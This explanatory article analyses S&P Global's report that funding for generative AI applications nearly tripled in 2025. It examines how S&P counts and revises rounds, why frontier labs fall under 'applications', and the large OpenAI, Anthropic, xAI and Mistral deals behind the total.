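# S&amp;P's finding that funding for generative AI applications nearly tripled in 2025

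## What did S&P report, and what does it count?

Generative AI (GenAI) is artificial intelligence that produces text, computer code, images, audio or video. Most of the startups that sell it are privately held, and they rely on investors because they spend far more on research and computing than they earn from customers. S&P Global Market Intelligence, one of several data firms that track this investment, reported in January 2026 that GenAI application startups had raised more than $95 billion in 143 funding rounds during 2025, much more money than in any earlier year.

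The wording of that finding comes from *S&P: Funding for GenAI Applications Nearly Tripled in 2025*, George Winslow's summary of S&P's data in TV Tech, a trade publication for the video industry. The increase came mainly from a few very large deals for frontier labs, the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, that train the most capable foundation models. Foundation models are large general-purpose models on which many products run. The fourth quarter was the second-strongest on record for GenAI applications. "Nearly tripled" applies only to applications. S&P separately counted funding for the industry's suppliers, which it calls AI infrastructure companies. That funding grew by about a sixth, from $30 billion in 2024 to $35 billion, also a record.

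S&P Global also made the general claim in its own name, writing in the announcement for a February 2026 webinar that GenAI funding "broke all records in 2025".

One detail in Winslow's account conflicts with S&P's other figures. Winslow lists OpenAI's $40 billion round among the contributions to the fourth quarter, but Iuri Struta, the S&P editor who covers GenAI funding, reported in April that the round closed on March 31, in the first quarter (Struta, 2025). By October, Struta (2025) had counted $73.60 billion for applications over the first nine months, which leaves only about $21 billion for the last three, roughly half the size of the OpenAI round. That amount fits the fourth quarter's rank as second-strongest, since the quarter previously in second place, the third quarter of 2025, had brought in nearly $19 billion. With OpenAI's $40 billion, the fourth quarter would have ranked first.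 The annual total is the same either way.

### How a funding round works

In a funding round, a private company raises money from investors, usually by selling new shares. Suppose a startup has 8 million shares and sells investors 2 million new ones at $10 each. The company receives $20 million and now has 10 million shares, worth $100 million at that price. This $100 million is the post-money valuation, so called because it includes the new cash. The pre-money valuation was $80 million, and the new investors own a fifth of the company.

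If a company raises $20 million at a $100 million valuation, a funding total such as S&P's counts only the $20 million. The difference between the two figures is very large for the biggest labs. In September 2025 Anthropic raised $13 billion at a post-money valuation of $183 billion, so the investors bought about 7% of the company, and S&P's total rose by $13 billion, not $183 billion. A valuation is also less certain than a sum raised, because it applies the price that some investors paid for a small stake to every share.

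A mega-round is a funding round of $100 million or more. Investors are often venture capital or private equity funds, which invest money from pension funds and other institutions (their "limited partners"). AI labs also raise money from their own suppliers. Microsoft and Amazon, which are hyperscalers (among the largest operators of cloud data centres), have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic respectively. In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which spends the money on the supplier's products. Winslow mentions this as one of the worries about the boom.

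Funding totals also exclude revenue. Startups usually report their sales as run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue, typically one month's, scaled up to a year. Anthropic's run rate of $7 billion in October 2025, for example, corresponds to about $580 million a month.

### Who does the counting

The $95 billion is a tally from a commercial database and doesn't reflect a rating analyst's opinion about whether the companies are sound. It comes from Market Intelligence, the S&P Global division that sells data, valuation services, analytics and software. S&P's credit ratings come from a separate division, S&P Global Ratings, which S&P Global notes has its own registration with the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a rating organization. The two divisions stayed separate when S&P Global reorganised Market Intelligence in July 2026 and moved its credit-risk analytics to Ratings (S&P Global,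 2026).

Private companies disclose much less than listed ones, so S&P has to piece their deals together. According to Fintech Sandbox's *S&P Global Marketplace*, a catalogue of S&P's datasets, the company collects transactions within 24 hours of their disclosure and records each round's size, type, and valuation before and after. Some of the valuations come from documents that companies file with US states. According to S&P Global's *Private Company Data*, those filings give the number of shares outstanding and their terms, which lets S&P do the same calculation as in the example above. BIIA's *S&P Global’s Acquisition of Kensho Technologies Hits Early Milestone* carries the announcement that S&P would also license records on private companies from Crunchbase, another database firm. S&P Global now advertises more than 907,000 funding rounds on its main platform, over 258,000 of them from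 Crunchbase.

These totals depend on disclosure. A round that nobody announces or files can be missing from the count, and one disclosed late changes the total for a year that has already ended. S&P warns of this with its monthly figures, for example in S&P Global's *Global rounds of funding value jumps 34% in January, led by X.AI* (2026). In January 2025, Struta (2025) put infrastructure funding for 2024 at almost $26 billion, but by October the figure had risen to $30.31 billion. S&P compared the 2025 record with this later figure, which it gave as "$30 billion".

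The $95 billion figure may also have changed. S&P Global's *S&P webinar* (2026) records Struta saying in July 2026 that GenAI application companies had raised $217.7 billion in the first half of that year, double the total for all of 2025. That would put the 2025 total at about $109 billion. Struta may have been loosely describing a multiple of 2.3, or S&P may have added some $14 billion of deals to its 2025 count by then. Either way, it seems best to read "more than $95 billion" as the count as of January 2026.

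The other number in the finding, 143 rounds, looks low. S&P logged 947 funding rounds worldwide in January 2026 alone, 160 of them in application software, and that was a slow month. A count of every small startup with a GenAI product would surely have passed 143 well before the end of the year. S&P probably follows a chosen list of companies. In October Struta wrote of "the companies included in Market Intelligence's analysis" and supplied a market map, a chart that sorts companies into segments. S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026) also gives a much broader figure, over $200 billion in 2025 funding for AI companies of every sort.

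### What S&P means by an application

S&P counts companies that build foundation models as generative AI application companies. Struta's January 2025 article describes the application layer as "encompassing foundation model creators and vertical applications", where a vertical application is one made for a particular industry or job. The category therefore includes OpenAI and Anthropic as well as firms like Synthesia, which makes AI video tools, and Instabase, which automates business processes. This is far broader than the everyday meaning of an application, which is a product that somebody uses for a task, such as a writing assistant or a coding tool, and which in this industry often runs on another company's model.

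Most of the $95 billion reported for GenAI applications went to the companies that build the models. This is the most important point of definition, because a reader who doesn't know it will conclude that investors are betting on the thousands of products built on top of models like OpenAI's.

There is a case for classing OpenAI's funding as application funding, because OpenAI sells ChatGPT, which it said in early 2025 had half a billion weekly users. But the label describes the company and is a poor guide to what the money bought. S&P has to file each round under a single heading, while Struta's April article places OpenAI among the few companies that own infrastructure, models and applications. The same article reports that OpenAI would use its $40 billion to expand its computing infrastructure, so a large part of the "application" money was always going to be spent on chips and data centres.

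S&P's AI infrastructure category covers companies that provide AI development platforms, data management, semiconductors and cloud computing. It includes Databricks (data tools), Cerebras and Groq (chips) and Lambda (rented computing power). The total counts only what investors put into such companies while they are private. It excludes hyperscalers' spending on their own data centres. CoreWeave, a large company specialising in cloud computing for AI, left the category when it listed on the stock market in 2025.

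S&P's figures for the first nine months of 2025 show how the parts fit together.

| Category | Who is in it | January to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI applications | Foundation model developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and companies selling GenAI products | $73.60 billion |
| AI infrastructure | Suppliers of chips, cloud computing, data services and development tools | $27.47 billion |
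| Remainder | Probably AI applications that are not generative | $9.10 billion |
| Whole GenAI and AI value chain | | $110.17 billion |

The first two lines add up to $101.07 billion. Struta gives a grand total of $110.17 billion but doesn't label the remaining $9.10 billion. It most likely went to older kinds of AI, since the market map has separate headings for "AI applications" and "GenAI applications", and the article discusses startups that use AI for self-driving cars. The map also has a heading for agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions on a user's behalf. Agentic applications are harder to separate from generative ones, because a company like Cognition, which makes coding agents, could fit under either heading.

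S&P's terms also vary between articles. The January 2025 article counts 171 rounds of "investment in GenAI" for 2024, which includes both applications and infrastructure. The 143 rounds counted for 2025 are for applications alone, so the two figures do not establish that the number of deals fell.

### Scale AI and other borderline cases

In the second quarter of 2025, Meta paid $14.8 billion for a minority stake in Scale AI, which labels data for foundation model developers. In July, Struta (2025) counted the deal as infrastructure funding, which made infrastructure the best-funded segment that quarter.

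Putting Scale AI under infrastructure is reasonable because S&P's definition includes data services. It is more doubtful that the deal was a funding round. Meta bought less than half of the company, which makes the deal an investment in form, but the same article also calls it an acquisition and an "acqui-hire", a purchase made to gain a company's staff. Scale AI's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work, and OpenAI and Anthropic stopped being customers. The deal was not much like the one in the example, where a startup sells a fifth of itself and keeps operating with $20 million in the bank.

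Infrastructure funding set a record only if the stake is counted in that category. If S&P still counted it there at the end of the year, the stake made up 42% of the $35 billion. Without it, infrastructure companies raised about $20 billion in 2025, a third less than in 2024.

S&P may not always have put Meta's stake in Scale AI in the same category. Fierce Network's *Applications in focus as GenAI funding growth skyrockets* (2025) reported on a July 2025 webinar where Struta said that applications had received four times as much as infrastructure in the first half of the year, out of a total of nearly $80 billion. That would leave about $16 billion for infrastructure, and the Scale AI stake would use up nearly all of it. But S&P's first-quarter figures already had infrastructure at around $4 billion before Meta's deal, so the stake would not fit in the remainder. Either "four times" was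 a rough figure, or the version of the data behind the webinar treated Scale AI differently.

It is also unclear whether S&P counts debt. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, raised $10 billion through a mix of loans and share sales. Three months later Struta named Anthropic's $13 billion round and the French lab Mistral's €1.7 billion round as the largest of the third quarter, but did not include xAI's deal. S&P may have dated that deal to the end of June. It may also have left out the loans, which would make sense, since a lender gets repaid and does not buy a share of the company.

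## Did funding nearly triple?

Funding probably grew by slightly less than "nearly tripled" suggests. Funding for GenAI applications in 2025 was about 2.6 times the last 2024 figure that S&P published before the headline appeared, and slightly more than three times S&P's first figure for 2024. "Nearly tripled" falls between the two, and Winslow, who reported it, gives no 2024 total for applications, so it is unclear which figure S&P used. S&P Global gave no multiple when it announced its February 2026 webinar.

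### Two figures for 2024

In January 2025, Struta (2025) put application funding for 2024 at "over $30 billion", up from $22 billion in 2023. The exact number can't have been much above $30 billion, because Struta also gave almost $26 billion for infrastructure and a little over $56 billion for the two together. By October 2025, Struta put the 2024 application total at $37.23 billion. $95 billion is just under 3.2 times the January figure and 2.55 times the October figure.

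Most people would take "nearly tripled" to mean a multiple between 2.75 and 3. That requires a 2024 base of roughly $32 billion to $34.5 billion, and S&P published no application figure in that range. The closest support comes from July 2025, when Struta gave a 2024 total of $58.7 billion for applications and infrastructure combined, about $2.7 billion more than the January total. If all of the difference went to applications, the base was about $33 billion and the multiple 2.9.

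But by the time of the headline, S&P was using October rather than July data for infrastructure in 2024, and it presumably took the base for applications from the October data too. The most likely explanation is that somebody rounded 2.6 up to three.

Struta's own forecast in October was that funding was "on track to more than double". In the first nine months of 2025, application companies had raised 1.98 times the total for all of 2024. To triple that total, they would have had to raise about $112 billion over the year, including about $38 billion in the fourth quarter, but they raised a little over $21 billion that quarter.

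| Year | Date of S&P's count | Applications | Infrastructure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | January 2025 | $22 billion | $6.86 billion | about $29 billion |
| 2024 | January 2025 | over $30 billion | almost $26 billion | over $56 billion |
| 2024 | July 2025 | | | $58.7 billion |
| 2024 | October 2025 | $37.23 billion | $30.31 billion | $67.54 billion |
| 2025 | January 2026 | over $95 billion | $35 billion | about $130 billion |

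Funding for applications and infrastructure together was about 1.9 times the 2024 total on the October base, so "nearly tripled" substantially overstates the growth in GenAI investment as a whole.

### Why the 2024 total kept rising

S&P's total for 2024 grew by about a fifth in the nine months after it first appeared. S&P attributed such changes to "subsequently acquired disclosures and updates" in the warning accompanying its monthly figures, both in November (S&P Global, 2025) and the following February.

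Reclassification, like late disclosure, can change a past total. When S&P adds a company to its GenAI list or moves it to another heading, the company's past rounds move too. Struta's July article includes Grammarly among the GenAI companies with large second-quarter rounds. Grammarly sold a grammar checker for years before it began to turn itself into a maker of general office tools. If S&P added it to the list only in 2025, any money it raised in 2024 would have been added to the 2024 total then.

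S&P hasn't said how much of the revision came from each cause, but the timing suggests that reclassification accounted for more of it than late disclosures. Late disclosures would probably arrive mostly in the first few months of the new year, yet S&P added less than $3 billion to the 2024 total between January and July 2025, and then almost $9 billion between July and October. Very large rounds seldom stay secret for nine months, so a few of them disclosed late probably don't explain the second increase. By October, Struta was also describing a broader field, "the entire GenAI and AI value chain", which is consistent with a longer list of companies.

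Which multiple is more accurate depends on why S&P revised its 2024 total. The 2025 total was a few weeks old when the headline appeared, while the 2024 total had been growing for most of a year. If the revision came mainly from late disclosure, it would be fairer to compare the 2025 total with S&P's January 2025 figure for 2024, which gives a multiple a little above three. If S&P mainly added companies to its list, the January 2025 figure leaves out companies that the 2025 total includes, and 2.6 is more accurate. The timing suggests that 2.6 is the better estimate, though perhaps slightly low.

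Infrastructure has the same problem. Its growth in 2025, about a sixth on the October figure for 2024, was 35% on the January one.

### Has the 2025 total risen too?

S&P may also have revised its 2025 figure upwards, to about $109 billion, if the "double" that S&P Global reported in July 2026 was exact. James (2026) made the same comparison four days earlier on S&P's blog, in *GenAI funding falls in Q2 2026*, but wrote that the $217.7 billion raised in the first half of 2026 was "effectively doubling" the 2025 total, which sounds more like an approximation. Both statements draw on the same data, so James's adds little support to S&P Global's.

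Raising the 2025 total from $95 billion to $109 billion would be an increase of about 15% in six months. That is comparable to S&P's revision of the 2024 application total, which rose by more than a fifth in nine months. The wording also slightly favours a revision, since a writer comparing $217.7 billion with $95 billion would normally say "more than double", which is more accurate and more striking. But James rounds loosely elsewhere, describing a quarterly fall of about 53% as a decrease "by half". S&P may well have raised the 2025 total, but it has not published a new figure, so $95 billion is still the number to use.

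If funding did reach $109 billion in 2025, it was 2.9 times the October figure for 2024, and "nearly tripled" is now a fair description, although it wasn't when it was written. This assumes S&P hasn't raised the 2024 figure again since October.

### The year by quarter

S&P published a figure for application funding in the third quarter of 2025, and the other quarters can be estimated from its other numbers. In April, Struta (2025) counted almost $48 billion for applications and infrastructure together in the first quarter. OpenAI's round made up $40 billion of this, and about half of the remaining $8 billion went to infrastructure, which leaves roughly $44 billion for applications. Subtracting the first and third quarters from the nine-month total gives the second quarter, and subtracting the nine-month total from the annual total gives the fourth.

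| Quarter of 2025 | Application funding | Without OpenAI's $40 billion |
|---|---|---|
| First | about $44 billion | about $4 billion |
| Second | about $11 billion | about $11 billion |
| Third | nearly $19 billion | nearly $19 billion |
| Fourth | a little over $21 billion | a little over $21 billion |

The second-quarter figure is the least certain of these. In July, Struta put first-half funding for applications and infrastructure at about $70 billion, including some $22 billion in the second quarter. Meta's stake in Scale AI accounted for $14.8 billion of the second-quarter total, so all other application and infrastructure companies had raised only about $7 billion. The October data imply about $11 billion for applications alone. S&P must have added several billion dollars to the first half over the summer, and xAI's deal could explain some of the increase if S&P dated the share sale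 to the end of June. Fierce Network's report on the July webinar implies that applications raised about $64 billion in the first half, compared with about $55 billion in the October data.

Even allowing for this uncertainty, the fourth-quarter total is too small to include OpenAI's $40 billion round, which Winslow placed in that quarter. OpenAI's investors paid in instalments over the year, which may explain why the round was associated with the fourth quarter. The $15 billion Anthropic round that Winslow also mentions does fit, although it would account for about 70% of the quarter's funding.

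Without the OpenAI round, application funding rose in every quarter of 2025. But applications and infrastructure together raised about $29 billion in the fourth quarter, only about 17% more than the $24.80 billion they had raised a year earlier, according to Struta's April article. S&P's later additions to its 2024 data may have narrowed the gap further.

The annual multiple is much larger because 2024 began slowly. Based on the $58.7 billion total, more than 40% of that year's money came in the fourth quarter. Struta calculated in April that GenAI companies had raised more in the two quarters from October 2024 to March 2025 than in the previous twelve quarters combined. The big increase in funding came in those six months, which were split between the two calendar years. The annual figures therefore compare a year that had the OpenAI round and three strong quarters with a year that had three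 weak quarters and one strong one.

### Did the number of rounds fall?

S&P counted 273 rounds in 2023, 171 in 2024 and 143 in 2025, but only the 2025 count leaves out infrastructure companies. If those companies closed more than 28 rounds in 2025, the combined total rose from 2024.

That could easily have happened. S&P counted 36 rounds in the first quarter of 2025 for applications and infrastructure together, a pace of 144 a year. Applications alone reached 143 by December, so either deals became more frequent after March or S&P added companies to its list. Fierce Network reported from the July webinar that the number of rounds in the first half was quite low compared with earlier years.

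The drop from 273 to 171 is better evidence of a decline, because both numbers come from Struta's January 2025 article and cover the same categories. However, the 2023 count had been open to late additions for a year longer.

S&P's average round grew from $33 million in 2022 to $133 million in 2023 and $407 million in 2024. The last two averages are higher than the total funding divided by the number of rounds. For 2024, $56 billion over 171 rounds is about $330 million. S&P probably averaged only the rounds whose size it knew. Its averages imply that it knew the size of about 138 of the 171 rounds in 2024 and 218 of the 273 in 2023, or about four fifths in each year. If so, about one round in five is counted as a deal but adds nothing to the funding total, so a year's total could also rise later as the sizes of those rounds become known.

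The $95 billion raised in 2025 was spread over 143 application rounds, an average of about $660 million each, or about $390 million without OpenAI's. A handful of enormous rounds pulls both averages up, so neither describes a typical deal. But smaller rounds had also grown. Advika Jalan, head of research at the venture capital firm MMC Ventures, told Struta in October that some startups with a team and no product would not consider raising less than $20 million.

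Venture and private equity investment as a whole moved in the same direction. Across all industries worldwide, the number of rounds S&P Global counted fell 36%, from 1,469 in January 2025 to 947 in January 2026, while their total value rose 87%. The true fall in the number of rounds is probably smaller, because S&P published the 2026 count only four days after the month ended, while the 2025 count included a year of late disclosures.

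## Which deals made the record?

Three deals make up about $68 billion of the $95 billion that S&P counted for GenAI applications in 2025. OpenAI raised $40 billion, Anthropic raised $13 billion in September, and Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA agreed in November to invest up to $15 billion more in Anthropic. The other 140 rounds totaled about $27 billion.

A headline amount can differ greatly from the money a company has received. The two sides may announce a deal before they sign a binding contract, or the contract may require the investor to pay later instalments only if the company meets a condition. Struta counted OpenAI's whole $40 billion in the first quarter of 2025, when OpenAI had not yet received any of it.

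### OpenAI's $40 billion

On March 31, 2025, OpenAI announced $40 billion of new funding at a post-money valuation of $300 billion (*New funding to build towards AGI*, 2025). It said the money would go towards research, computing infrastructure and better tools for ChatGPT's users. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had been valued at $157 billion in October 2024 and that the data firm PitchBook ranked the new round as the largest of all time. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investment group, led the round. Microsoft and the investment firms Coatue, Thrive and Altimeter also took part, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI bags $40B in funding, increasing its post-money valuation to $300B* (2025).

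SoftBank described the investment more cautiously than OpenAI did. SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) gives the amount as "up to" $40 billion, with $10 billion to be paid in April and as much as $30 billion in December. SoftBank planned to pass $10 billion of the total on to co-investors, so it would pay at most $30 billion itself.

The size of the second instalment, due in December, depended on OpenAI changing its legal structure. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit controlled the for-profit subsidiary that SoftBank was investing in. SoftBank would pay $30 billion if the subsidiary completed a "recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025, or in some circumstances by early 2026, and $10 billion if it didn't. An economic waterfall is the rules for who receives a company's profits, how much and in what order.

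So half of the headline amount was uncertain when S&P counted it, and OpenAI couldn't remove that uncertainty alone. As late as September, it had only a nonbinding agreement with Microsoft on the reorganisation and still needed approval from regulators in California and Delaware, according to S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2025). If the reorganisation had failed and S&P had corrected its total, application funding for 2025 would have been about $75 billion, twice the October figure for 2024.

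The $300 billion valuation also depended on all the money arriving. SoftBank put the pre-money valuation at $260 billion, so with only half the money the post-money valuation would have been $280 billion.

OpenAI eventually received the full amount. The first $10 billion closed on April 15, according to SoftBank Group (2025), with $7.5 billion from SoftBank's Vision Fund 2 and the rest from co-investors. In October, OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter, according to SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). SoftBank finished paying on December 26, 2025, when it invested another $22.5 billion. According to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025), co-investors put in $11 billion instead of the planned $10 billion, the round totaled $41 billion, and SoftBank's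 stake rose to about 11%.

S&P's $40 billion is sound for the year as a whole, and even slightly low. But if S&P dated money by when it arrived, application funding in the first quarter would fall from about $44 billion to about $4 billion, and in the fourth quarter it would rise from about $21 billion to at least $44 billion, the highest of the year.

SoftBank's investment converts into preferred shares with a "1x liquidation preference". If another company buys OpenAI at a low price, SoftBank can take back what it paid before holders of common stock receive anything. The $300 billion valuation is based on the price of these preferred shares.

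### Anthropic's four deals

Anthropic raised money three times before the Microsoft and NVIDIA deal. Quartz's (2025) list of the year's largest AI rounds, based on Crunchbase data, includes a $1 billion round led by Google in January and a $3.5 billion round led by the venture capital firm Lightspeed in March. The March round valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, according to Tech.eu's *Anthropic raises $13 billion at $183 billion valuation* (2025).

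The $13 billion round followed on September 2. Anthropic (2025) said the round was complete, led by the investment firm ICONIQ and co-led by Fidelity and Lightspeed. Orrick, Anthropic's law firm, wrote in *Anthropic Raises $13B Series F at $183B Post-Money Valuation* (2025) that the purpose was to expand the company's capacity. The $183 billion valuation was about three times the one in March, but it included the $13 billion in new cash. Without that cash, investors valued the business at $170 billion, about 2.8 times as much as six months earlier.

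The November deal was much less definite. Anthropic (2025) announced that NVIDIA was "committing to invest up to $10 billion" and Microsoft up to $5 billion, but gave no valuation or payment date. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, twice the maximum it could receive from the two investors. Others soon omitted the words "up to." Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* (2025) reported a combined $15 billion investment, and by January Winslow was calling it a $15 billion round.

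At least some of this money seems to have arrived in 2026. When Anthropic (2026) announced a $30 billion round in February, it said the round included "a portion of the previously announced investments from Microsoft and NVIDIA". If S&P put the full $15 billion in 2025 and the full $30 billion in 2026, it counted that portion twice.

Anthropic's later accounts suggest a rough upper limit of $13 billion on what Microsoft and NVIDIA had paid it by the end of 2025. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the business of AI, reviewed the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before a planned stock market listing. The company had raised $141.1 billion to date, and financing had brought in $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026 alone, which leaves about $30 billion for the years before 2026. The three earlier rounds of 2025 account for $17.5 billion of that, so at most about $13 billion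 could have come from Microsoft and NVIDIA. The real amount must be lower, because Anthropic had also raised money before 2025, from Amazon among others. This calculation assumes that the two totals cover the same kinds of financing, which may not be quite true.

How this deal is counted makes a large difference to S&P's finding. Without it, application companies raised about $80 billion in 2025, or 2.1 times the October figure for 2024. The fourth quarter would drop to about $6 billion and no longer be the second-strongest on record. S&P wasn't alone in counting the whole amount, since CB Insights' *AI of the tiger* (2026) gives Anthropic a 2025 total of $32.5 billion, the sum of the four deals at face value.

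### xAI's loans and shares

xAI had to pay a steep interest rate on the borrowed part of its $10 billion July deal, Struta reported. The Crunchbase list in Quartz has a smaller deal for the same month, $5.3 billion from SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. That is probably the share sale without the loans, although SpaceX may not have been the only buyer.

S&P's totals for the first nine months suggest that it left the loans out. Application companies raised $73.60 billion in that period. OpenAI accounts for $40 billion, Anthropic for $17.5 billion, Mistral for about $2 billion, and companies that don't build foundation models for $8.77 billion, by Struta's count. That leaves about $5.3 billion for xAI and every other model developer, too little to include a $10 billion deal.

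The remainder matches the $5.3 billion on the Crunchbase list, but that may be a coincidence. Two other young labs, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, raised $2 billion each in the same months, and S&P should have counted them too. If it did, the remainder would include only about $1 billion from xAI.

S&P seems to exclude loans from some of its funding totals but not others. Its monthly count for all industries attributed 44% of January 2026's $45.54 billion, or about $20 billion, to xAI. That round was mostly debt, with only $7.5 billion in equity, according to CB Insights. Because the round belongs to 2026, it isn't part of the 2025 record.

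### Mistral's €1.7 billion

Mistral's round in September was the largest in 2025 for a European model developer, but small by the standards of the American labs. Struta reported that the company raised €1.7 billion at a post-money valuation of €11.7 billion, so the investors bought about 15% of it. ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-production equipment, led the round. NVIDIA, venture capital firms and the French state investment bank Bpifrance also took part.

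Mistral's deal, worth about $2 billion, made up about 2% of the year's application funding. S&P Global described it as symbolically important because many European commentators worried that the EU was falling behind the United States and China. ASML was also an unusual lead investor because it is an industrial company with a use for Mistral's products. S&P Global expected Mistral to support ASML's AI strategy.

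### Announced, committed and paid

The largest announcement of 2025 is missing from S&P's total altogether. In September NVIDIA and OpenAI announced that NVIDIA would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, more than S&P counted for all GenAI applications that year. S&P Global explained the mechanism: NVIDIA would buy nonvoting shares, and OpenAI would spend the money on NVIDIA's chips. NVIDIA would pay in stages, as OpenAI brought each gigawatt of computing capacity into operation, starting in the second half of 2026. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.)

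In February 2026, NVIDIA was still "finalizing" an agreement with OpenAI and warned that the two companies might not complete it, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). S&P was right to leave this deal out of its 2025 count.

| Deal | Headline amount | Status of the commitment | Paid by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, led by SoftBank | $40 billion | Contract signed in March; $20 billion depended on OpenAI's reorganisation | $41 billion |
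| Anthropic, March | $3.5 billion | Completed round | $3.5 billion |
| Anthropic, September | $13 billion | Completed round | $13 billion |
| Microsoft and NVIDIA in Anthropic | $15 billion | "Up to" $15 billion, with no published schedule | Unknown, but probably well under $13 billion |
| xAI, July | $10 billion | Loans and shares together | Unknown |
| Mistral, September | €1.7 billion | Completed round | €1.7 billion |
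| NVIDIA in OpenAI | $100 billion | Still under negotiation in February 2026 | Nothing |

Most of the money in the record total had actually been invested by the end of the year. The one large exception is the Microsoft and NVIDIA commitment, which makes up about 16% of the total.

### What remains without the largest deals

The three largest deals accounted for 2% of application rounds in 2025 but 72% of the money. Without them, the average round falls from about $660 million to about $193 million.

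Even the $193 million average is too high for a typical round, because the other 140 rounds still include some very large ones. Removing Mistral's round and Anthropic's two smaller ones lowers the average to about $150 million. Removing the next largest rounds would lower it further, so any cutoff would be arbitrary.

One very large round can pull the average far above the typical round. Suppose five startups raise $10 million, $20 million, $30 million, $40 million and $900 million. The average is $200 million, though four of the five raised $40 million or less. The median, or middle value, is $30 million, and it would stay there even if the largest round grew to $9 billion. A median would be a better guide to the typical GenAI round of 2025, but S&P has not published one.

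In earlier years, S&P seems to have known the size of only about four fifths of the rounds it counted. If the same was true in 2025, the $95 billion came from about 115 rounds, and the average excluding the three largest was about $240 million. The rounds of unknown size were probably small, since companies like to publicise large ones, so this higher average is no closer to the size of a typical deal.

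The funding looks even more concentrated when sorted by company. If S&P counted all four of Anthropic's deals at face value, Anthropic received $32.5 billion and OpenAI $40 billion, together about 76% of the application total. The rise in the annual total therefore depended mainly on two companies and their investors.

The same pattern appears outside S&P's GenAI category, though less strongly. According to CB Insights, mega-rounds took 79% of all AI funding in 2025. S&P Global (2026) described a venture market splitting in two, with capital concentrated at opposite ends. Garfinkle (2026), in *2025 U.S. VC deal value soared to $339.4 billion, says PitchBook*, warned that heavy funding for a few favoured AI companies did not mean venture capital as a whole had recovered.

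### Why frontier labs raise so much

Computing is an AI lab's main expense. The lab pays first for training, in which thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months to adjust a model's internal numbers until it predicts its training data well. It must pay for this before the model earns anything, and again for the next model. Serving users adds to the bill because the chips have to run the model for every request. An AI lab's computing bill therefore grows with its popularity, whereas conventional software costs very little to run for one more customer.

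In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic had revenue of $376 million and spent about $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue, according to Parekh. That is about $940 million in three months. At that rate, Anthropic would use up the entire $3.5 billion March round in less than a year if it had no revenue. Other figures in Parekh's account imply that computing made up roughly 70% of the company's operating costs in the first half of the year.

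In 2025, Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion and an operating loss of more than $8 billion, according to Almazora (2026) in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*. The company therefore cost more than $12 billion to run, nearly as much as it raised in the September round. The prospectus also shows a net loss of $42 billion, but $34 billion of that was an accounting charge, according to Dina (2026) in *We must pay Google the difference*, so not all of the loss was money spent.

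Anthropic's three completed rounds brought in about twice its operating loss, so past losses don't fully explain the fundraising. Labs also need money because they have to reserve chips and data centre space well before they use them. By September 2026 Anthropic had agreed to buy $518 billion of computing, and Dina reported that most of that commitment could not be cancelled. A lab that signs such contracts has to persuade suppliers that it can pay even if its revenue grows more slowly than it hopes.

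Some labs also want to own their computers. Struta said one reason for the move towards private data centres is that renting from a hyperscaler makes a lab dependent on a company that sells rival products. xAI was among the first to build a large private data centre. OpenAI followed with Stargate, a project it had announced with SoftBank in January 2025 to build data centres for its use in the United States. Mistral later set out plans for its own computing infrastructure with support from the French government. Ownership gives a lab more control over when it can train a new model, but the lab or its partners must pay for buildings and chips before the data centre serves any users.

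When SoftBank explained its investment in OpenAI, it called "massive computing power" essential to better models and presented the $40 billion alongside Stargate.

Competition for staff also raises costs. Few researchers have trained the largest models, and Meta was trying to hire them away from OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence in 2025 while its own next model was running late. Struta named both talent and computing resources as reasons for the surge in funding. The labs don't break down the money in their funding announcements, so it is unclear how much went on pay.

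Labs could borrow more, as xAI did. But lenders expect regular interest and repayment, which is difficult for a company that loses money, and xAI's steep interest rate reflects that risk. Shareholders can wait much longer for a return. In OpenAI's case, SoftBank expected to finance its April payment to the company with loans from Mizuho Bank and other lenders. S&P would count that money as an investment in OpenAI, though SoftBank would be responsible for repaying the loans.

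## How much went to companies that do not build foundation models?

Companies that don't build foundation models raised $8.77 billion in the first nine months of 2025, by Struta's October count, roughly an eighth of the $73.60 billion that went to GenAI applications as S&P defines them. Most readers would call these companies "AI apps". They sell products such as coding assistants, search tools and software for doctors, and they usually run on a model that another company trained.

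| Period | All GenAI applications | Companies that don't build foundation models | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $22 billion | $3.06 billion | about 14% |
| 2024 | $37.23 billion | $7.70 billion | 21% |
| January to September 2025 | $73.60 billion | $8.77 billion | 12% |

The 2023 share is rough, because the $22 billion comes from S&P's January 2025 data and the $3.06 billion from its October data.

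In 2024, app makers' funding grew 2.5-fold, while model developers' funding grew by a little over half. In 2025, model developers' funding grew faster. App makers raised about 1.5 times as much per month as in 2024, while the category as a whole raised about 2.6 times as much. OpenAI accounts for most of that gap. Without its $40 billion round, app makers would have had 26% of the nine-month total.

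S&P hasn't published a full-year figure for app makers. Extending the nine-month pace to December gives a rough estimate of $11.7 billion, but the fourth quarter included a $2.3 billion round for Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor. If S&P counted the Microsoft and NVIDIA deal with Anthropic in full, all other application companies raised about $6 billion in the fourth quarter. App makers would then have raised at most about $15 billion in 2025, roughly twice their 2024 total. So "nearly tripled" is wrong for the companies people usually mean by "applications".

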